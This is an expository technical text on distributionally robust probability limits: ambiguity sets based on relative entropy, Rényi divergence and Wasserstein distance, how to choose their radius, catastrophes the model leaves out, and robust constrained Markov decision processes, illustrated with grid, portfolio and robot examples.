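With relative entropy, ε′ is roughly ε × exp(−1 − d/ε) once d is well above ε. A radius of 0.01 is ten times the limit, so it cuts the permitted probability by a factor of about 60,000. The effect on reward depends on the shock's tail. In the earlier example, where an agent chooses its exposure to a random shock, this radius leaves the agent with 39% of the exposure that the ordinary limit allows if the shock is exponential, but only 0.4% if the shock follows a power law with exponent 2.

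### Choosing the radius

Jiang and Guan suggest a statistical rule for setting the radius, and *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses the same rule. For B possible outcomes and n observations, the radius for relative entropy is the 95th percentile of a χ² distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. With 30 outcomes, this is about 21/n. An operator with 2,000 observations has a radius of about 0.011, and for ε = 0.001 the permitted probability under the model is only 9 × 10^−9. Reducing the radius to 0.001 takes about 21,000 observations.

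The rule is an approximation for large samples and a finite list of outcomes. It is least reliable for outcomes so rare that the data contain few or none of them. Jiang and Guan also use it as a rough guide for continuous quantities, but say there is little research to guide this use.

The rule also covers only sampling error. Suppose the agent's model gives the shock a power-law tail with exponent 3 when the true exponent is 2. With no allowance for error, a limit of 0.001 leads to a true probability of 0.01. A radius of 0.001 reduces this to 0.0029, still above the limit, and a radius of 0.01 reduces it to about 0.000007.

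The set does not contain the true distribution in either case, because that distribution's relative entropy from the model is about 0.095. A set large enough to contain it would lower ε′ to about 3 × 10^−45 and permit almost no exposure. Shocks above 100 contribute only about 0.0005 of the 0.095. The rest comes from smaller shocks, so most of the radius accounts for errors that hardly affect the risk of a rare catastrophe.

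Jiang and Guan tested both kinds of set on share portfolios from 2008 to 2011. In each of 100 trials, they picked four of 30 assets at random and chose new weights every 30 trading days using the previous 2,000 days of returns. The table gives final wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Method | Average | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Limit based on relative entropy | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Limit based on moments | 1.01 | 0.82 |
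| Highest past average return, no limit | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The comparison does not include an ordinary chance constraint, so it cannot separate the benefit of robustness from the benefit of having any limit. Jiang and Guan also do not report how often the portfolios missed their targets. They recommend divergence sets for industries with plenty of data and moment sets for those with little.

### Catastrophes missing from the model

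A set based on relative entropy has the same gap as exponential utility. If the simulator leaves out ice storms, every distribution in the set also gives them zero probability, so a policy that fails only in ice storms passes the probability limit at every radius.

Whether a divergence has this gap depends on the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* states the usual convention that an outcome missing from the model adds its probability under Q times this limit to the divergence. The limit is infinite for relative entropy and the χ² divergence, so both have the gap. It is 1 for the variation distance, which allows missing outcomes a total probability of up to d/2.

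Jiang and Guan's remedy is to smooth the model so that every outcome has a positive probability, for example by replacing each recorded observation with a small normal distribution. The answer then depends on the smoothing. Suppose the largest of 1,000 recorded losses is 50, the normal distributions have a standard deviation of 5, and a catastrophe is a loss above 100. The smoothed model gives the catastrophe a probability below 10^−26, which comes from the shape of the normal curve, not from evidence about such losses. At a radius of 0.01, this raises the highest probability of catastrophe in the set from zero to about 0.0002. A policy with this risk would pass a limit of 0.001 but fail one of 0.0001.

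Dey and Mehrotra (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set*, found a related problem when allocating energy at a charging station for electric vehicles. They modelled demand as a mixture of several normal distributions. One ambiguity set could change only the weights of the fitted components, while the other could also move the components and change their spread. (They measured the radius by Wasserstein distance instead of a divergence.)

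The station had to meet its constraint with a probability of 95%, 97% or 99%. With fixed components, the solutions missed the target at every radius. Raising the radius from 5 to 10 made no difference, and the success rate for the 99% target stayed at 96.04%. When the component means could move by up to 10%, solutions met all three targets at the largest radius tested for that set, 0.01. A larger radius therefore did not make up for a set that contained too few kinds of distribution. Letting the components move raised costs by about 1.5% to 5% across the settings tested.

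### Reversing the divergence

An operator can close the gap by measuring the divergence in the other direction and requiring KL(P‖Q) ≤ r. Suppose P is the record of n runs without a catastrophe, so that p = 0. If a distribution Q gives the catastrophe probability q, its divergence in this direction is at least −log(1 − q). The highest probability in the set is therefore

q = 1 − exp(−r)

With r = log(1/δ)/n, this becomes 1 − δ^(1/n), the earlier upper limit for a clean record, which is about 3/n when δ = 0.05. The two agree because this set contains exactly the distributions that make the recorded data at least δ times as likely as P does.

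This radius gives a 95% guarantee for one policy that the operator fixed in advance. For K policies, replacing δ with δ/K gives the union bound from the previous section. A set that covers every possible policy needs a radius large enough to contain the whole true distribution. With 30 outcomes and the same statistical rule, that radius is again about 21/n, so after 3,000 clean runs the highest probability of catastrophe in the set is about 0.007 instead of 0.001.

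Reversing the divergence does not correct the simulator, because more simulated runs without ice storms shrink the radius towards zero. The operator could keep a fixed radius, such as 0.0005, to allow for omissions. But then every policy that never fails in the simulator but could fail in some unmodelled event gets the same worst-case probability, 0.0005. The allowance makes the operator more cautious but does not identify which of these policies are vulnerable to ice storms.

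### Robust extreme-value tails

Extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the data by fitting a standard family of distributions to the largest observations. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) puts an ambiguity set around the fitted tail to allow for errors in this extrapolation.

A set of distributions Q whose relative entropy KL(Q‖P) from the model P is at most d provably contains extremely heavy tails, however small d is. If the model gives an event a tiny probability p, the highest probability in the set is roughly d/log(1/p). This worst case falls only about as fast as 1/x if the model's tail is exponential, with p = e^(−x), and only as fast as 1/log x if the tail is a power law. For example, an exponential model gives a loss above 200 a probability of about 10^−87, but with d = 0.01 the worst case is about 0.00005. The highest expected loss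 over such a set can be infinite, which would make a robust ceiling on CVaR impossible to meet. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) recommends relative entropy only for light tails.

Blanchet and Murthy therefore use the Rényi divergence of order k > 1, which is

log E_P[(dQ/dP)^k] / (k − 1)

and approaches relative entropy as k approaches 1. If the model's tail is a power law with exponent a, the worst-case tail has exponent a(k − 1)/k. With k = 3, an estimated exponent of 3 becomes 2. The radius changes only the constant in front of the tail. Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing the order so that the worst-case tail matches a confidence interval for the estimated one. In one of their examples, ordinary extreme value analysis severely underestimated an extreme quantile and the robust version covered it.

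This method is useful if the analyst has the right kind of tail but the wrong exponent. If the model has a light tail, every distribution in a set of order k > 1 has a tail lighter than any power law, so no radius is large enough to include a true power law. With k = 1 the set includes power laws, but also the extremely heavy tails that make the limit so restrictive. If losses in the model cannot exceed some maximum, they cannot exceed it under any distribution in either kind of set.

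Instead of choosing a tail family, *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* assumes only that the density is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that it falls more and more slowly, as it eventually does in all the common families. The analyst estimates the density and its slope at the threshold, and the probability beyond it, then finds the worst convex tail that fits those estimates. One test used 200 observations to bound the probability of a value between 4 and 5, where there were no data.

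| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| True probability | 0.0021 |
| Recorded frequency | 0 |
| Fitted generalised Pareto tail | 0.0011 |
| Worst convex tail | 0.0088 |

The fitted tail's 95% interval missed the true value. The convex bound covered it but was about four times too high. In another test, with a power-law tail and exact information up to the threshold, the bound was up to about eight times too high.

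A convex tail has no second peak, so assuming convexity can rule out a separate kind of disaster that causes losses of a particular size. The assumption also does little to limit the total probability of losses above b, because a convex tail can spread much of its probability over arbitrarily large losses. If the density at the threshold matches an exponential, half of the probability beyond the threshold can lie above b, however large b is. An operator with ε = 0.001 would then need a threshold that losses exceed with a probability of at most 0.002, and enough data near it to estimate the density and its slope.

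## Robust probability limits built from Wasserstein distance

A set based on relative entropy gives no probability to an outcome that the model omits. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A distribution can therefore be close to the recorded data and still include unrecorded outcomes.

### The cost of moving probability

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, use the definition

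W(P, Q) = min E‖ξ − ξ′‖

where ξ follows P, ξ′ follows Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two. This is the least average distance that probability must travel. The ambiguity set is a ball that contains every distribution within a distance r of the N recorded samples, each of which has probability 1/N.

Suppose an operator has records of 1,000 winter days with no ice on a power line. Moving one day's worth of probability, 0.001, to a day with 20 mm of ice gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 from the records, so a ball of radius 0.02 includes it. In general, a ball of radius r allows probability q to move a distance D only if qD is at most r. If every sample is at least D away from an outcome, the ball can therefore give that outcome a probability of at most r/D.

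This works only if the simulator has a variable for ice, because the distributions in the Wasserstein ball cover only the variables in the simulator's data.

### A condition on the samples nearest to danger

Let d_i be the distance from sample i to the unsafe region, with the nearest samples first and d_i = 0 for samples already inside. To make failure as likely as possible, an adversary with a budget of r moves the nearest samples into the region first. The robust limit holds if the budget cannot move more than a share ε of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to

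(1/N) × (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_εN) ≥ r

for any r > 0. If εN is not a whole number, the last sample counts in part, a convention that *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) also uses.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 days of peak demand data, ε is 0.005 and r is 0.05 megawatts. The seven highest peaks were 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 megawatts below the grid's capacity. The five smallest distances add up to 30, and 30/1,000 is 0.03, which is less than r, so the plan doesn't meet the limit. The adversary can move six of these days and 57% of the seventh into failure, which makes the failure probability about 0.0066. Four more megawatts of capacity would raise the five distances to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, which add up to 50, exactly enough to meet the limit.

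Xie (2018), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, reaches the same condition by putting a price λ on each unit of movement. The worst-case probability is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − λd_i) }

In the example, the best λ is 1/14, which again gives 0.0066. Requiring this minimum to be at most ε and dividing by λε turns it into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR:

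r/ε + CVaR(−d) ≤ 0

where CVaR averages over the worst share ε of the samples. In other words, the samples nearest to danger must be at least r/ε away on average. For the planner, r/ε is 10 megawatts and the average is 6, so the shortfall is again 4.

Xie also gives two simpler conditions. The limit certainly holds if every sample is at least r/ε from danger, but the planner would need eight more megawatts to meet this condition, instead of four. The limit certainly fails if more than a share ε of the samples are closer than r/ε. Passing this second check doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. The planner's existing capacity passes, because only four days are closer than 10 megawatts, but it is still four megawatts short of meeting the limit.

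Even in its CVaR form, this constraint does not limit severity, because a sample inside the unsafe region has a distance of zero however large its loss is. An optimiser can therefore accept very large losses in a few samples if the others are far enough from danger. To limit severity too, an analyst can assign negative distances to samples inside the region. Chen and colleagues find that this popular approximation can give much worse solutions than the exact condition. The exact condition is harder to solve because it needs a yes-or-no variable for each sample, but an ordinary chance constraint on the same data already needs those variables.

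### The margin for rare failures

If εN is below 1, the sum contains only a fraction of one sample, and the condition becomes

d_1 ≥ r/ε

so every sample must be at least r/ε from danger. With r = 0.01 and ε = 10^−4, that is 100 units. Tightening ε to 10^−6 raises it to 10,000 units. The margin grows a hundredfold when ε falls a hundredfold, whereas the margin for a known mean and variance grows only tenfold.

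A variant called the type-2 distance weights probability by the square of the distance it moves. Moving probability ε over a distance D then reaches the radius r when εD² = r², so the margin is r/√ε, or 1 unit instead of 100 at ε = 10^−4. Part of this reduction comes from using the same r for both distances. The type-2 distance between two distributions is never smaller than the ordinary one, so a ball that contains the true distribution may need a larger radius.

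*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) measures the type-2 distance from a normal model instead of from samples. The worst-case probability is then the model's probability for an enlarged unsafe region, which includes every point within some distance u of the original region. The adversary moves all the probability in the added strip into the original region, and u is the distance at which these moves use up the budget.

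One of their examples has two normal variables and a wedge-shaped unsafe region. The table compares the probability under the model, which follows from the shape of the wedge, with their estimate of the worst-case probability for a radius of 0.001.

| Distance to the unsafe region (standard deviations) | Probability under the model | Worst case in the ball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^−3 | 2.4 × 10^−3 | 1.8 |
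| 3 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | 2.4 × 10^−4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10^−6 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.5 × 10^−9 | 3.1 × 10^−6 | 360 |

Allowing for the same small error in the model barely changes the worst-case probability of the most common failure, but it accounts for almost all of that probability for the rarest. An operator with a limit of 10^−6 would have to reject the policy in the last row, even though its risk under the model is less than a hundredth of that limit. Ahn and colleagues prove that the worst-case probability eventually falls no faster than the inverse square of the distance, while the probability under the normal model falls faster than exponentially.

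The paper's main contribution is a way to calculate such numbers with little computation. In the last row, its estimate has about 220,000 times less variance than ordinary simulation with the same number of samples, or about 25,000 times less after allowing for computing time. The remaining error is about 0.04%, which would leave very little for a search over policies to exploit. The method requires a convex unsafe region, and the proofs cover only normal models.

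### The radius in practice

For the ball to contain the true distribution, its radius r must be at least the distance between that distribution and the samples. For a single quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, this distance averages about 0.31/√N, or 0.01 for 1,000 samples. If the unsafe region lies in that range, no sample can be more than 1 unit from it, so r/ε must be at most 1. Reducing the average distance to that radius takes about 98,000 samples at ε = 0.001 and 9.8 million at ε = 10^−4. A fresh test of one policy needs about 3,000 clean runs at the first value of ε and 30,000 at the second.

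More dimensions make this much worse. Every part of the true distribution has to move at least as far as the nearest sample. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, that distance averages at least 0.43 for 1,000 samples and at least 0.22 for a million. It shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. With a million samples and ε = 0.001, the required margin is at least 220 units, but no two points in the cube are more than 3.2 apart, so a policy fails the limit if any part of the cube is unsafe for it.

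The operator may not need the ball to contain the whole distribution. Whether a policy fails often depends on one number, such as a weighted sum of demands, whose distribution is much easier to estimate. A radius chosen for such sums can shrink roughly as 1/√N, with an extra factor of about √10 to cover every choice of ten weights if the data are well behaved. With a million samples, the radius would be about 0.001 instead of 0.22. At ε = 0.001 the margin is still about 1 unit, and keeping it constant as ε falls requires a sample size proportional to 1/ε².

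Xie recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation, to avoid excessive caution. The operator finds a policy for each candidate radius using part of the data, then checks how often it fails on the rest. This is reasonable if failures are common. But if the permitted daily risk ε is 10^−4 and 1,000 days are held back, a policy with ten times that risk has a 37% chance of showing no failures on those days. An operator who then picks the radius whose policy earns the most reward, among those that passed, is again optimising against estimated risk, but over radii instead of policies.

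The possible answers can be far apart. In this example, daily peak demand again follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 50, but the planner does not know the distribution. The highest of 1,000 recorded peaks is 1,162 megawatts, which is typical for a sample of that size, and ε is 10^−4.

| Radius (megawatts) | Capacity required | True probability of failure |
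|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,163 | 5.6 × 10^−4 |
| 0.0024 | 1,186 | 10^−4 |
| 0.01 | 1,262 | 8 × 10^−8 |
| 2 | 21,162 | practically zero |

Statistical theory would suggest the last radius, because it is roughly the average distance between the true distribution and 1,000 samples from it. But that radius requires 21,162 megawatts of capacity for a demand of 1,000, which nobody will build. The planner then has to choose a smaller radius, without the guarantee that justified the method. The data give little indication of whether 0.0001 or 0.0024 is enough, and with a heavier tail the right radius would be larger.

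### The centre and contents of the ball

A ball centred on a better model can have a smaller radius. Dey and Mehrotra simulated two-dimensional data from three separate clusters, then fitted both a single normal distribution and a three-cluster distribution to the data. A type-2 ball centred on the normal distribution would need a radius of at least 2.23 to include the three-cluster distribution. A ball centred on the three-cluster distribution could be much smaller.

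In the charging-station study, the results also depended on how far the mixture's components could move. When their means could move by up to 5%, the best solution for the 99% target achieved 98.49% on new data, compared with 99.17% when they could move by up to 10%. Problems using sets with movable components also took hours to solve, often reaching the 24-hour time limit, whereas those using sets with fixed components and a small radius took as little as a minute or two.

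### Limits for particular conditions

A policy can meet a limit on average risk and still have a high risk in some conditions. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and a policy fails with probability 0.08 on stormy days and 0.002 on other days. Its average risk is 0.0098, which meets a limit of 0.01, but its risk on stormy days is eight times the limit.

*Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (Yang, Jiang and Lyu, 2026) applies the limit to days that resemble the one ahead. Each sample records both the conditions, such as the forecast, and the outcome. Within the allowed Wasserstein distance, the adversary can move an outcome into the unsafe region or change which samples count as similar days. For example, if the day ahead is stormy, it can change a calm day with a failure into a stormy one, so that the failure counts. The operator also sets a minimum probability for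 similar days, because the conditional probability is undefined if they have zero probability.

If the operator calibrates both the radius and this minimum, any policy that passes meets the conditional limit with high confidence. However, the adversary can break a conditional limit by moving much less probability than an overall limit would require. If stormy days are a tenth of all days, making 1% of them fail requires moving only 0.1% of the total probability. With r = 0.01, the stormy days nearest to danger must therefore average at least 10 units from it, whereas an overall limit of 0.01 requires an average of only 1 unit for the nearest days of any kind.

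Yang and colleagues tested the method on deploying anaesthesiologists. With enough data, it scheduled less spare capacity when demand was likely to be low and more when it was likely to be high, which improved the balance between cost and reliability. They also found that using only data from similar days makes the data more relevant but leaves fewer observations of extreme outcomes. For rare catastrophes, an operator's data from similar days may contain no failures.

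Most of the paper is about making these problems solvable. On transport problems with 1,000 samples, its improved formulation solved all 12 test cases in a median of about 40 seconds, while the basic one reached the one-hour limit on every case. The improvement makes it practical to use more of the available data, but it does not help the operator choose the radius.

### Errors in the distance and the unsafe region

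The guarantee depends on how the operator measures distance. Suppose a line fails at 20 mm of ice, none of the recorded days had any ice, r is 0.01 and ε is 0.001. If the unit is a millimetre, the worst-case probability is 0.01/20 = 0.0005 and the policy passes. If the unit is a centimetre, failure is 2 units away, the worst-case probability is 0.005, and the policy fails. With several variables, the operator also has to decide how many millimetres of ice are equivalent to a 10 km/h rise in wind speed. A search for reward will favour policies that fail only in conditions that the chosen distance places far from the recorded days, even if those conditions are likely in reality.

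For a loss that is a weighted sum w·ξ and a failure threshold b, the condition for rare limits becomes

largest recorded loss + (r/ε) × ‖w‖* ≤ b

where ‖w‖* is the most that the loss can rise when ξ moves one unit. For a portfolio split equally among 100 assets, it is 0.1 if the operator uses ordinary straight-line distance, and 1 if the operator measures distance by the largest change in any single asset. The second choice treats a simultaneous fall in all 100 assets as no further away than a fall in one.

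This margin can also prevent a position from falsely appearing to offer riskless profit. Suppose a long-short position gained at least c per unit in every recorded period. Enlarging it makes it look safer only if c exceeds (r/ε)‖v‖*, where v is the position's weights per unit. The margin therefore acts like the earlier penalty proportional to position size, and it is usually large when limits are strict.

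Researchers may choose a distance partly for computational convenience. Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz (2026), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, minimise the worst-case VaR of a loss that depends on an uncertain matrix, as in some portfolio problems. They measure distance by the largest change in any entry of the matrix, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Under this distance, a one-unit movement can raise the loss of every permitted decision by exactly 1. When εN is below 1, each decision's worst-case VaR is therefore its largest recorded loss plus r/ε. A larger radius then raises the reported risk of all decisions equally, so it does not change which one the optimiser chooses.

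The distance between a dangerous state and a safe one can also be zero. If the records give only total precipitation, 20 mm of freezing rain and 20 mm of ordinary rain are the same point. If the operator labels that point safe, no radius will help, because the adversary can only move probability into outcomes that the operator has labelled unsafe.

More generally, the method takes the unsafe region as given. If the line in the example really fails at 8 mm, the worst-case probability with distance measured in millimetres is 0.00125 instead of 0.0005, and the operator has approved a policy it should have rejected. The ball gives some protection against small errors in the unsafe region. In Ahn and colleagues' setting, if the true unsafe region lies within the enlarged one, its probability under the model is still at most the reported worst case. But covering these errors leaves less protection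 against errors in the distribution. The ball gives no protection if the policy can fail in an entirely different way, such as through a software fault unrelated to the weather.

### Actions that change the distribution

A single ball can cover every policy only if the policies do not affect the conditions they face. Suppose the planner with 1,262 megawatts of capacity cuts the price of electricity, and average demand rises by 100 megawatts. The probability of failure becomes about 0.0006, six times the limit. The new distribution is 100 megawatts from the old one, while the ball's radius was 0.01. If the price cut also increases reward, the search will choose it, because the ball does not account for the rise in demand.

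The planner could build a separate ball for each price. Each would need its own data or a model of how demand responds, and the search would favour prices whose effect the planner had underestimated.

Reinforcement learning deals with part of this problem by letting the next state depend on the action. A robust constrained Markov decision process applies the cost limit to a whole set F of transition models:

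max over f in F of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

where J_c(π, f) is the expected cost of policy π under model f. In the special case where the expected cost equals the probability of catastrophe, this is a robust limit on that probability.

To make the calculation manageable, researchers usually assume that the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, an assumption called rectangularity. F then contains every combination of one distribution from each set F(s, a), where F(s, a) lists the possible distributions of the next state after action a in state s. The worst-case cost V satisfies

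V(s) = Σ π(a|s) × { c(s, a) + γ × max over q in F(s, a) of E_q[V(s′)] }

with the sum over actions a. A program can solve this one state at a time, because the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices elsewhere. Without some such assumption, even finding the worst-case cost of a fixed policy is computationally intractable in general.

Independence can make the answer too pessimistic. Suppose a robot crosses ten streets, each with an accident probability of 0.001, or 0.003 if the street is icy. If the operator knows that at most one street is icy, the worst-case risk for the whole route is about 1.2%. A rectangular set cannot include that limit, so it allows all ten to be icy and gives about 3%.

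It can also give too little protection if the operator builds a separate 95% confidence set for each combination of state and action. As with separate sets for each policy, some will miss the true distribution, and the search will tend to lead the robot to states and actions whose sets understate the danger. Correcting for this makes every set larger.

Long tasks also require a larger margin. If each step has its own Wasserstein ball of radius r and the catastrophe is a distance D from every ordinary state, the adversary can move probability r/D into the catastrophe at each step, or about 10r/D over ten steps. With r = 0.01 and a limit of 10^−4 on the whole task, D must be about 1,000 units, compared with 100 for a single decision.

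Adding a cost limit to a robust process also makes a Lagrange multiplier harder to use. The model that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost, so the solver has to track both. In an ordinary constrained process, the solver can replace a coin toss between two policies with a single policy that has the same average reward and cost. That replacement depends on the transition probabilities, so a single policy may not match the coin toss under every model in F. If the solver considers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, there may then be no multiplier that leads to the best permitted policy.

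This framework still assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If pedestrians learn that a robot always stops for them, more of them may step into the road. The transition probabilities for the same state and action then differ because the robot's overall policy has changed. The set F covers this only if the operator made it large enough to include the pedestrians' response, which does not appear in records from before the robot's introduction.
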